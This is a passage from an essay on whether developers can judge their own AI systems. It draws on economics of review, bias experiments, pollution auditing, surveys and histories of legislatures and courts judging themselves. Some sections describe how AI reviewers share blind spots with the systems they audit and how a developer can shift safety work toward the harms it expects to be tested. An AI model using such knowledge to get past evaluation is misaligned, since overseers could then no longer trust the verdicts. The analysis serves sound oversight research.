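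If nobody can appeal, an authority can check decisions at random. Shavell contrasts this monitoring from above, by someone uninformed, with appeals, which are monitoring from below by someone who already knows whether the decision was sound. Random checks are more expensive because the authority has to pay for them even when decisions are sound, but they can still deter bad ones. Our developer gains 4 from releasing a bad system. If an inspector checks one release in five, always recognises and blocks bad systems, and can impose a penalty above 16, the developer would lose on average by releasing them. An inspector who checks fewer releases or misses some bad systems would need a larger penalty.

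### Who guards the inspector

The inspector may be lazy or corrupt too, and so may whoever supervises the inspector. Hobbes had used a similar regress to argue that some judge must be last. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked whether the regress makes it impossible to enforce rules at all. His title comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it pointless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought that reading any newspaper was enough to see that Glaucon was wrong, but he considered Juvenal too pessimistic.

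Hurwicz observed that a chain of guards can close into a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so no fourth guard is needed. But he attached the condition that being watched makes a guard behave truthfully, which assumes much of what we wanted to establish. The three guards could instead divide the treasure among themselves, and each would then have a reason to keep quiet about the others. Hurwicz notes elsewhere in the lecture that when everyone else breaks the rules, a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by following them.

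The circle needs someone who would rather expose a theft than share in it. Hurwicz calls people with the integrity and the power to discipline lower guardians "intervenors", and thinks they exist but are rare. Self-interest can also be enough. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own. Senior judicial officials eventually set up a sting, and the corrupt members were prosecuted. The officials had not been elected, but the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

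Elections can also complete a circle of guardians, because voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corruption and the lowest guards protect the voters. Hurwicz therefore places citizens above all other guardians, but says this requires an aroused public. Voters who never learn of a doubtful safety verdict cannot punish anyone for it, so the lack of an appellant is a problem here too.

Hobbes and Hurwicz can both be right, because Hobbes asked who has authority and Hurwicz asked why people obey rules. Officials whose rulings are final may still fear dismissal. But more levels of review do not guarantee better behaviour. Shavell shows that with several levels of appeal, the first judge may stray from what the highest court wants by as much as the combined costs of all the appeals. His result is also good for society only if the highest court wants what society wants.

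### Shared blind spots and predictable tests

All these calculations treat the reviewer's errors as unrelated to the developer's. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, drop that assumption for AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the developer and the reviewer each miss a share m of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is r, from 0 to 1, the probability that both miss a fault is m² + r × m(1 − m). If each misses 30%, both miss 9% when r is 0, 19.5% when r is 0.5, and 30% when r is 1, where the reviewer catches none of the faults the developer missed.

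This can turn our better reviewer from a net benefit into a net loss. Suppose the developer releases bad systems only because it overlooked their faults. With r at 0.5, a reviewer who catches 70% of all faults will catch just 35% of those the developer missed. If one in ten systems that reach the reviewer is bad and f is still 0.2, review now leaves society worse off by 0.2 per system.

Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of r, the reviewers are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so when r is 0.5, any number of them is worth less than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. Errors can coincide even without shared components, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander also recount an older experiment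 in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to one specification and found that they failed together much more often than chance would predict.

Reviewers can also miss faults because they depend on the developer for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a second agent of the same family and the provider's own logs, would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They reach this estimate by assuming that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and that the internal team reports what it finds 60% of the time. A reviewer whom the developer selects and pays may also have a reason to find fewer faults, an effect that economists have measured in other industries.

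Finally, a developer that knows what the reviewer will test can prepare for it. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor that divides its attention among several kinds of harm, and a developer that sees the division and moves its safety work towards the harms that get the most scrutiny. The auditor therefore has to consider the developer's reaction when choosing what to examine, because checking where past harms were worst could lead the developer to neglect something else. Keeping some tests secret would make it harder for the developer to prepare, but also harder for outsiders to judge whether the reviewer had tested the right things.

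## Experiments and surveys on biased judging and its acceptance

In experiments, psychologists have found that people who have a reason to prefer one answer tend to believe it, even when they are trying to be accurate and would earn more by being right. If the staff of AI developers behave like the people in these experiments, their interest in releasing a system will lead them to sincerely underestimate the harm it may do, and liability will restrain them less.

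### The same evidence and opposite roles

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The students worked in pairs, with one playing the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other playing the defendant. Each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and the researchers rewarded guesses close to the true figure, $30,560. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

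In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $21,800 higher than the defendants'. Both sides had read identical evidence, and the researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the roles must have caused most of that gap. The gap also made settlement harder, and 35% of these pairs failed to settle.

The other 23 pairs also had to write down the weaknesses in their own case, after the researchers warned them that disputants often overlook these. The gap between the two sides' guesses shrank to about $4,700, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and only one pair failed to settle. The writing seems to have mattered more than the warning. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had only told disputants about the bias, which changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. Those disputants expected their opponents to be biased but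 seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists ways its assessment could be wrong, which resembles the writing exercise. But the students wrote their lists before committing to a guess, and a list that a company writes after reaching a conclusion may help less.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. In a 1995 experiment that supports this explanation, people who learned their role before reading the file settled less often than people who read the file first. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found the same pattern, but the effect was substantially smaller, so the original figures may overstate it. An AI developer's staff always know whose model they are testing, but the developer could reduce the problem by having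 people grade test results without knowing which model produced them.

The bias appears quickly. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise with 391 students at two American law schools. In groups of three, they acted out a Supreme Court argument in an insider-trading case, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one playing a justice. Most had known their role for 40 minutes or less when Spamann asked who would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The share among justices was in between. In two of the six semesters, half the students first saw a reminder that their job as an advocate was over and that Spamann wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer", but the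 reminder had no detectable effect.

Spamann could show that at least one side was biased but not how far either side's estimate was from the truth, because nobody knows the correct probability that the government would have won. His exercise offered no reward for winning, which suggests that arguing for a side is enough to make people favour it. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Glöckner and Engel found that people who had acted as prosecutors or defence lawyers still made biased predictions of the court's ruling after they had left the role.

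### Auditors with a client

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied professional auditors, who might resist the bias better than students. The 139 participants came from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, and nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five problems for which the accounting rules gave no clear solution. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

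This difference is modest but statistically significant. The two groups also gave their own figures for the disputed items, and these did not differ significantly. But the client was imaginary, so it could not pay the auditors fees or take its business elsewhere, and they had reasons to be on their guard. The consent form's title mentioned bias, and all the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

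Moore and colleagues then tested whether people can drop the bias when paid to. In each of two experiments, 112 people, mostly in their twenties, worked in groups of four as the buyer of a fictional company, its seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients, then gave the researchers a private valuation. The researchers told them to be as impartial as possible and paid them an extra $3 if the valuation came within $3 million of a figure from a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel had valued the company at $14 million.

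In the first experiment, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When the researchers asked how much their role had shifted their valuations, the two sides' answers added up to about $1 million, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. Some agents earned more if their client got a good price, and others received a fixed fee, but this made no significant difference to their private valuations. In the second experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the gap was still $5.2 million. More than half of these agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only a quarter were.

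Money may still matter. Each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six conditions, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every agent also had the same $3 bonus for accuracy, so we know that the bias persisted despite the bonus but not whether it would have been worse without it. Someone who could lose a career by being wrong may also try harder to be accurate than someone offered $3.

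Bias can also affect how people view the rules meant to control it. Carnegie Mellon University describes research by Loewenstein and colleagues into how professionals judge conflict-of-interest policies. Objections to one hospital's policy had made the researchers wonder whether the same complaints would sound ridiculous if made about another field. They found motivated bias, including among financial planners. Loewenstein observed that medicine and finance have generally made their own rules. AI developers also do this when they write safety frameworks.

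In all these experiments, both sides get the same evidence. This isolates bias, but it also removes the main advantage of judging oneself, which is that insiders often know more. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may favour it and still assess it more accurately than an impartial outsider. Vermeule's defence of expert boards depends on that possibility, which experiments of this kind cannot rule out. To rule it out, researchers would have to compare insiders' and outsiders' verdicts with a known right answer.

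Unlike participants in the experiments, who were assigned their roles at random, an AI developer's safety staff chose their jobs, some of them because they fear the technology. Those fears may offset their bias toward their employer, or the company may hire mostly people who share its optimism. Companies also decide in groups, so a colleague may point out a weakness that a student working alone would have missed, unless everyone in the group wants the release to go ahead.

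### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. The report went to the state's pollution board, which could fine or close the factory. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could work for a factory more than three years in a row, and the board could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

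Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly selected 233 plants for four changes and left the other 240 under the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay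 also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, taking independent measurements at the same chimneys and drains the auditors had reported on. The auditors did not know they might be checked. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it.

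Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not suspiciously low. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-checks under the old system were within the limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. With assigned auditors, the gap was about 5 points, so the reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them at random, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

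About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

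The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement and remained above the limits. This is to be expected, since the board reserves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. The auditors could only report, so plants probably cleaned up because they expected the board to act on more reliable reports. The experiment did not test what honest audits would achieve where nobody can impose such penalties.

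The experiment also cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received all four. The changes probably depended on one another. Paying auditors from a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient one, and back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since they would still want plants to rehire them. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence about two of the changes. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised they could be back-checked there too. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonus began or which firms had recently been back-checked, so something else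 may explain these results.

No plant in either group certified its own emissions, so the experiment compares outside auditors who depended on the plants with outside auditors who were more independent. It is most relevant to evaluators whom an AI developer chooses and pays. A developer's own staff depend on the company at least as much as the auditors depended on the plants, but they may have more to lose from a disaster.

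A back-check also needs a measurement that a second person can repeat. Two engineers can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar results. Two teams could also run the same test on the same AI model, if the developer let them. But Anthropic has set no numerical limit for CB-2, so the teams could get identical results and still disagree in good faith about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

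### Whether losers accept the ruling

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged trials in the laboratory to learn which procedures people consider fair. They reported in *Procedural Justice* (1975) that both winners and losers preferred procedures in which each side could present its case to ones in which the judge controlled the investigation. Many later experiments found that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they have had a chance to speak.

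People may value the chance to speak because they hope to change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested this with 179 undergraduates who had to work towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, so influence mattered to them. But those who spoke too late to change the goal still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did.

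Letting people give their opinion after a decision can make them more willing to accept it, but it cannot make the decision more accurate. An AI developer could hold public consultations, publish long explanations and answer every complaint politely, and people might trust its verdicts more even if none of this ever changed a verdict. Conversely, replacing a friendly but biased judge with a brusque but accurate one might make rulings better but less popular.

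A fair procedure may also do less to win acceptance than these experiments suggest. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues ran many experiments on public decisions, some with imagined cases and some in real settings. Fair procedures increased acceptance, but by far the strongest influence was whether people liked the outcome.

Social media companies are a closer comparison to AI developers, because they write rules about what users may post and then decide who has broken them. In a large online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against automated decisions to remove content or suspend users. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy, or the system as more accountable. The paper's title, *"At the End of the Day Facebook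 Does What It Wants"*, quotes a participant. People who believe this may see an appeal to the same company as pointless.

Changing who decides had more effect. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made them. They regarded panels of experts as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of other users. Here too, whether users agreed with a decision mattered more than the process behind it.

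These experiments measure legitimacy in the empirical sense, among people who received a ruling or at least read one. The people at risk from an AI model may never hear that its developer has judged it safe, so the experiments are weak evidence of whether the public accepts such verdicts, and we have to rely on surveys instead.

### Whom the public wants to test AI

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a nationally representative Gallup survey of American adults, which Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates to April and May 2025. Asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before their release, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These figures total 157%, so many people chose more than one answer, and some of those who wanted companies to run tests must also have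 wanted outsiders to. Far fewer, 16%, supported letting each company write its own rules.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Of the respondents, 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, the same share supported requiring companies to disclose their safety test results, and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say and 16% thought the companies should.

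The remaining 35% were not sure, which is a reason to treat the larger figures with caution. The disclosure question recorded only degrees of support or opposition, and people who have never thought about a subject will often support a precaution that sounds sensible. Verasight also asked about a particular model: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The US government received 30% and the model's developer, Anthropic, 14%, but 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Hurwicz placed citizens above all other guardians on the condition that they were aroused, and most of these citizens had not been following the case.

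Other surveys had similar results for independent experts but not for the government. Fathom (2025), an organisation that promotes new approaches to governing AI, found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern it, 50% trusted technology companies and only 35% trusted the federal government to do so effectively. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

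The sponsors' interests may have shaped these questions. The answers are less contradictory than they look, because Fathom asked whom people trusted to govern AI well, while Verasight asked who should prevail in a dispute. Someone may consider the government incompetent and still not want a company to make the final decision about its own product. No respondent had to choose between an independent tester who knew little about a system and a company tester who knew a great deal, which is the choice at issue in Vermeule's argument. The answers also cannot show which tester would be right more often.

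In May 2025, Gallup asked 3,007 American adults whether they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The question was about firms that use AI rather than the few that build the most powerful systems. 31% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some", up from 21% in 2023. Businesses may have become more careful in those two years, or people may have grown used to the technology even if businesses used it no more carefully.

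## Legislatures, judges and states that ruled on their own powers

Experiments can show that people favour their own side, but not how a body uses final authority over a century or two. Legislatures provide better evidence of that. Many have decided disputes over their own seats, and because most of those decisions helped one party at another's expense, historians can count how often each party gained.

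### Election petitions in the House of Commons

In eighteenth-century England, a defeated parliamentary candidate who blamed bribery, unqualified voters or a biased returning officer could petition the House of Commons. *Controverted elections* (Harris, 2020) explains that the House heard some petitions itself but sent most to its Committee of Privileges and Elections, whose membership reflected the balance of the parties. The largest party used the committee to unseat its opponents. Between 1715 and 1754, the House never heard 70% of the petitions from opposition candidates. Some of those petitions were presumably weak, and Harris gives no matching figure for the government's supporters, so the figure alone doesn't prove bias. But members made little effort to appear impartial. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the House of Lords said in 1839 that under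 the old practice few members had stayed to hear the witnesses, and the rest had come in from the library to vote with their party.

Losing candidates began to petition less often. Littleton (2020), in *‘Manifest injustice and glaring violation of all truth’*, counts 99 petitions after the election of 1722 but only 61 after that of 1727, because the Tories had realised that petitioning gained them little. The drop in complaints could therefore have been mistaken for an improvement in the system.

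The majority's control had limits. Sir Robert Walpole, the prime minister, swore that no member recommended by Lord Bruce, an opposition organiser, would keep his seat. In 1735 Walpole's supporters tried to unseat Bruce's candidates at Marlborough, but the government gave up after its majority in votes on the case fell from 45 to 4 within six weeks. Bruce had lobbied hard. Littleton adds that the court of King's Bench had already decided one of the central charges, and lawyers in the Commons refused to overturn a court's ruling by a vote. The ruling did not bind the House, but it made a partisan decision embarrassing.

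In January 1742, the House of Commons voted on a petition over the Chippenham election, and Walpole's side lost by one vote. He treated the defeat as a loss of confidence and resigned two weeks later. The result showed which side controlled the House, but it was very weak evidence of who had won the election.

In 1770 George Grenville, a former prime minister then in opposition, persuaded Parliament to change how the Commons judged disputed elections. Under his Act, the clerk drew 49 members' names by lot, and the two sides took turns striking off names until 13 remained. Each side then chose one more member, making a committee of 15. The government could no longer choose the judges or bring in members to vote who had missed the evidence. Supporters of the reform wanted to stop justice from being "sacrificed to numbers". Fewster (2016) quotes the phrase in *Before and after the Grenville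 Act*, a study of two elections at Morpeth. Pressure from ministers and other powerful people had helped to decide the petition from the first election, in 1768.

Drawing lots made it harder for a party to control the result, but the judges were still members of Parliament and often amateurs. Contemporaries complained that each side used its strikes to remove the other's ablest men. In a Commons speech early in 1868, reported in Hansard, Benjamin Disraeli credited Grenville with ending party struggles over petitions for nearly a quarter of a century, but said that complaints about expense and inconsistent decisions had continued. Parliament tried new kinds of committee in 1839 and 1848. Under the 1848 system, six respected members selected four colleagues and a chairman for each case. These five took an oath, heard sworn witnesses and followed the precedents of the courts. Disraeli thought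 no better tribunal of members could be designed, yet this one had still failed.

By then, members' loyalty to each other was at least as great a problem as their loyalty to party. Disraeli complained of corrupt bargains to withdraw petitions, which often concealed worse offences than the ones committees examined. *Tackling electoral corruption* (Rix, 2018) quotes *The Times* calling the committees "the softest of tribunals" because each judge remembered that the accused was a fellow member. Drawing members by lot and striking names can protect one party from another but can't correct a leniency that all the members share.

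After the 1865 election, royal commissions investigated four especially corrupt towns and found that 64% of voters in Lancaster had been involved in corruption. Local inquiries like these uncovered more than committees in London did, partly because witnesses were thought more likely to be honest in front of their neighbours. In 1867 the government proposed that barristers chosen by the Speaker should try petitions locally, with an appeal to the House. A select committee of MPs went further and recommended that the House give up its jurisdiction altogether.

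The judges did not want to try election petitions, objecting that they were already overworked and that angry partisans would damage their reputations by questioning their decisions. In response, Disraeli proposed a separate court of three salaried members, but Parliament finally gave the work to judges of the existing superior courts. In July 1868, according to Hansard, some MPs asked whether a judge who had once been a party politician could be trusted with a petition against an old opponent. Another member replied that politicians lost their politics when they joined the bench. He was probably too optimistic, but a judge at least had no seat to defend and did not have to work with the accused afterwards.

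In *Guarding the Guardians*, Eggers and Spirling (2014) conclude from theory and data that moving these trials to judges was an important step in cleaning up British elections. Parliament also took other steps, introducing the secret ballot in 1872 and strict limits on campaign spending in 1883.

The Commons gave up the final decision only after almost a century of trying to repair its own tribunals. Public embarrassment and self-interest both contributed. Parliament had just given many more men the vote, and Rix notes that members worried about how much a larger electorate would cost them. Members who expected to pay for bribes at the next election therefore had a reason to want a stricter judge.

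### The House of Representatives

The United States Constitution makes each house of Congress "the Judge of the Elections, Returns, and Qualifications of its own Members", and neither house has given that power away. *Partisanship and Contested Election Cases in the House of Representatives, 1789-2002*, by the political scientist Jeffery Jenkins, covers all 601 election disputes that the House considered in that period. The person whose election was disputed won 407, the challenger won 128, and the House declared the seat vacant in the other 66.

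Excluding vacancies, the majority party's candidate won 50.2% of the cases that involved one. This figure may understate partisan bias, because majority-party candidates brought 72% of all the challenges, and Jenkins suspects that many of these were weak cases filed in the hope of a friendly hearing. He therefore looked separately at cases that divided the committee responsible, assuming its members would agree to reject a frivolous claim. The majority party won nearly 70% of those. When a challenger unseated the holder, the majority party gained the seat in 91 of 106 cases (85.8%).

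The last figure exaggerates the bias, because a party that brings more challenges should win more seats even if the judge is impartial. If challengers from both parties had been equally likely to succeed, the majority would have won about 72% of the seats. The majority's challengers appear to have been a little more than twice as likely to succeed as the minority's. If the majority's cases were also weaker on average, as Jenkins suspects, the House favoured them by more than that.

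None of these figures shows who really won the elections. Between 1881 and 1901, Republican majorities in the House awarded 20 seats in the former Confederate states to Republicans and none to Democrats. These decisions were plainly partisan, but southern Democrats were using fraud and violence to keep Black citizens, who mostly supported the Republicans, from voting. Federal troops had left, and a challenge in the House was the main remedy left. Many of the Republicans may have been the rightful winners, and a neutral tribunal that trusted the official count might have made more mistakes than the House did.

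The House's decision in Kunz v. Granata, from the Congress of 1931–33, is harder to defend. Peter Granata, a Republican, had won an Illinois seat by 1,171 votes. A recount under a Democratic board then put his opponent, Stanley Kunz, ahead by 1,288. Republicans claimed the recount had produced ballots nobody had seen before. The House gave Kunz the seat, which gave the Democrats a bare majority, even though its committee never received the disputed ballots or the testimony.

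Such reversals have become rare. Between 1921 and 2002, challengers won only five of 128 cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Contested Election Cases in the House of Representatives* identifies at least three successful challengers in 107 cases between 1933 and 2011. But Jenkins's voting data suggest that members have not learned to judge impartially. In the twentieth century, when the House took a recorded vote on a disputed election, most members of one party still opposed most members of the other about 80% of the time. These were probably the most contentious cases, since the House settled most disputes without a recorded vote.

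Jenkins thinks the Republicans stopped using contests mostly because they gained little from them. The cases took up time that the party wanted for legislation. Of the 15 successful southern challengers who ran again, only two won outright at the next election. After the elections of 1894 and 1896 made the party dominant in much of the North, it no longer needed southern seats to control the House. The House still has the power to decide contests, and a party that needs a few seats could use it. In 1985 a Democratic House refused to seat a Republican whom Indiana had certified as the winner, ran its own recount and seated his Democratic opponent, whom the recount put ahead by four votes. The USC Bedrosian Center's *It’s Been More Than 30 Years Since The House Reversed An Election* reports that Jenkins and his colleague Stewart warned in 2018 that contests could return while neither party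 is dominant.

The courts have limited what the House may judge. In 1967, after an inquiry found that Adam Clayton Powell had misused public money, the House voted 307 to 116 to exclude him, although voters in Harlem had re-elected him. In Powell v. McCormack (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the House could exclude an elected member only for failing the Constitution's qualifications of age, citizenship and residence, all of which Powell met. The House could have expelled him for misconduct by a two-thirds vote, and more than two-thirds had voted to exclude him. But members had believed that exclusion required only a simple majority, and the Court would not assume that they would have voted the same way on expulsion.

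In Powell's case, the Court accepted that the House may judge whether its members meet the qualifications in the Constitution, such as age, but objected to its adding a new one, such as good character, and applying it to a man already elected. The Court was more deferential in Nixon v. United States (1993). The Senate had removed Walter Nixon, a federal judge, after letting a committee hear the evidence. The Constitution gives the Senate the sole power to try impeachments, and the Court found the word "try" too imprecise to let judges decide how the Senate must do it.

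### Judges accused of bias

Recusal is a judge's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict of interest or possible bias. Nobody can count mistaken recusal decisions the way Jenkins counted seats, because no recount would reveal whether a judge was biased. The evidence here is mostly legal rules and individual cases.

*Perceptions of Justice* (Bassett and Perschbacher, 2013) compares the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Africa. In all five, a litigant who thinks a judge is biased normally has to ask that same judge to withdraw. Precedents in the United Kingdom, Australia and South Africa indicate that someone else can review a refusal by a judge of the highest court, but the United States and Canada have no procedure for such a review.

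The danger is clearest in Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co. (2009). Hugh Caperton had won $50 million from Massey in a West Virginia court. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent more on electing Brent Benjamin to the state supreme court than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused three requests from Caperton to step aside, saying he had no direct financial interest in the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the risk of bias was so serious that his participation violated the Constitution.

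West Virginia's court then heard the appeal again without Benjamin, and Massey won again, by four votes to one. In Britain, the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 1998 that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet could face extradition. The Lords set that ruling aside because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, had not disclosed his links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. A new panel also allowed the extradition to proceed, though on far fewer charges. A biased judge may reach the same result that unbiased judges would have reached. Two cases are too few to show how often that happens, and the losing side had good reason to want a second hearing even if the result stayed the same.

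The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, reports that supreme court justices in about 35 American states rule on requests for their own recusal, and that only the US Supreme Court, which takes very few cases, can review those rulings. The center wants a different judge to decide each request first, and wants judges to give written reasons that an appeal court can examine.

Defenders of the present system fear that judges would misuse a power to remove one another from cases. North Carolina's supreme court had to consider such a power in a case about amendments to the state constitution. One justice had sat in the legislature that proposed the amendments, and another's father was a defendant. Both were Republicans, and Democrats held a four-to-three majority on the court. The court let each justice either decide personally or refer the question to the full court. Orth (2023), in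 *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, agrees that litigants have a right to an impartial judge, but argues that the court had no constitutional authority to disqualify a justice, even one who referred the question to it.

Chief Justice John Roberts made a related argument about the US Supreme Court in his annual report for 2011. If the justices could review each other's recusal decisions, he wrote, they could influence the outcome of a case by choosing who took part in it. A lower court can usually replace a judge who withdraws from a case, but the Supreme Court cannot, so one recusal may leave it evenly divided.

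In November 2023, after press reports about gifts and travel that justices had accepted from wealthy friends, the US Supreme Court published its first code of conduct, signed by all nine justices. Under the code, a justice should withdraw from a case when a reasonable and informed person would doubt that the justice could be fair. But each justice still decides personally whether to withdraw, and the code creates no body to receive complaints or impose penalties. In lower federal courts, by contrast, judges handle complaints against other judges. In 2024 Justice Elena Kagan suggested that the Chief Justice could appoint a panel of experienced lower-court judges to enforce the code. Members of Congress have also proposed bills to create an enforcement procedure, but as of 2026 the code still has no outside enforcer.

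The argument from independence is strongest against control by politicians, who might threaten justices over unpopular rulings. It is weaker against Kagan's proposal, since lower-court judges hold their posts for life, though they might be timid or resentful because the justices can overturn their decisions. But requiring justices to publish their reasons for refusing to withdraw from a case would not give anyone power over them. The Court has not adopted even that rule, so independence does not seem to fully explain its position.

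### Promises that states interpret for themselves

States have gone further than judges by writing the right to judge themselves into their legal commitments. In 1946 the United States agreed to let other countries that had made a similar commitment sue it at the International Court of Justice, except in disputes about matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction. Senator Tom Connally of Texas added the words "as determined by the United States of America" to that exception. The Court's statute gives the Court the power to settle disagreements about its jurisdiction, so it was doubtful from the start whether a state could reserve that power for itself.

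The Connally reservation could also be used against the United States, because states accept the Court's jurisdiction on a reciprocal basis and any country it sued could invoke the same exception. In 1955 Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner, killing passengers who included several Americans. When the United States sued, Bulgaria declared the matter domestic. American lawyers first argued that such a declaration could not be arbitrary, but that argument would have let the Court question America's own declarations too. The United States withdrew it and then dropped the case.

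France had a similar reservation, and Norway used it against France in the Norwegian Loans case (1957), about bonds that Norway had sold to French investors. The Court accepted Norway's objection and dismissed the case. Since neither country had challenged the reservation, the majority did not decide whether it was valid. The British judge Hersch Lauterpacht agreed that the Court could not hear the case, but he thought this was because France had never legally accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

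A state that promises to appear in court for every dispute except those it decides to exclude cannot break that promise. If it refuses to appear, it has decided that the exception applies, so it has still kept its promise. The promise does not require it to do anything. Lauterpacht therefore concluded that such a declaration stated a political intention and created no legal obligation. He also thought that the Court could not delete the exception and enforce the rest, because France would not have made the promise without it.

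One could reply that a state must use the exception honestly. Norway itself had told the Court that a government would abuse its right if it called a plainly international dispute domestic. Promising to appear "unless we honestly believe that the matter is domestic" is different from promising to appear "unless we don't want to", because a state can break the first promise by lying about what it believes. Lauterpacht did not think a requirement of honesty could save the French declaration, because its wording left the determination to France, and a court that overruled France for being unreasonable would be rewriting the terms.

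A contract can let one party judge whether a condition has been met and still bind that party, if a court is willing to look for bad faith. In Mattei v. Hopper (1958), a developer agreed to buy land in California on condition that he obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out, arguing that the developer had promised nothing because he could always say he was dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court enforced the contract because the developer could reject leases only if he honestly disliked them.

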